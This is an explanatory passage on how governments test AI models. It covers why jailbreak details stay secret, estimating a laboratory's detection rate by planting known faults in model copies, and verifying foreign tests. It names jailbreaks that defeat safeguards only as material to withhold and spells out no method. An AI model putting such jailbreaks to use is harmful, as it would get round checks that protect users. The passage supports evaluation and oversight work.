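Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. Canada's AI safety institute, in work that AISI summarizes, recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive questions on weapons and hacking, as well as details of successful jailbreaks.

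A regulator can learn how good a foreign laboratory is without seeing its questions. It could plant 20 known faults in copies of a model and ask the laboratory to find them. If the laboratory found 18, its measured detection rate would be 90%, although with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, but the result would still be a better estimate of d than the laboratory's reputation.

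Checking how another government tested a model requires some cooperation, which even companies in the same country find difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Rival governments have more to hide. If one refuses to show how it tested a model, others have good reason to give its report little weight and arrange another test. They can test a model with open weights, such as Kimi K3, without the rival's permission.

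Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept. Komaitis prefers a network of separate institutions to a single overseer. One agency would be simpler for suppliers, but its mistakes would affect every country. Two laboratories that each find 80% of faults would together find 96% if they missed faults independently. If both used the same questions and methods, the second might find almost nothing that the first had missed, so governments that adopt common standards should also let each laboratory run tests of its own.
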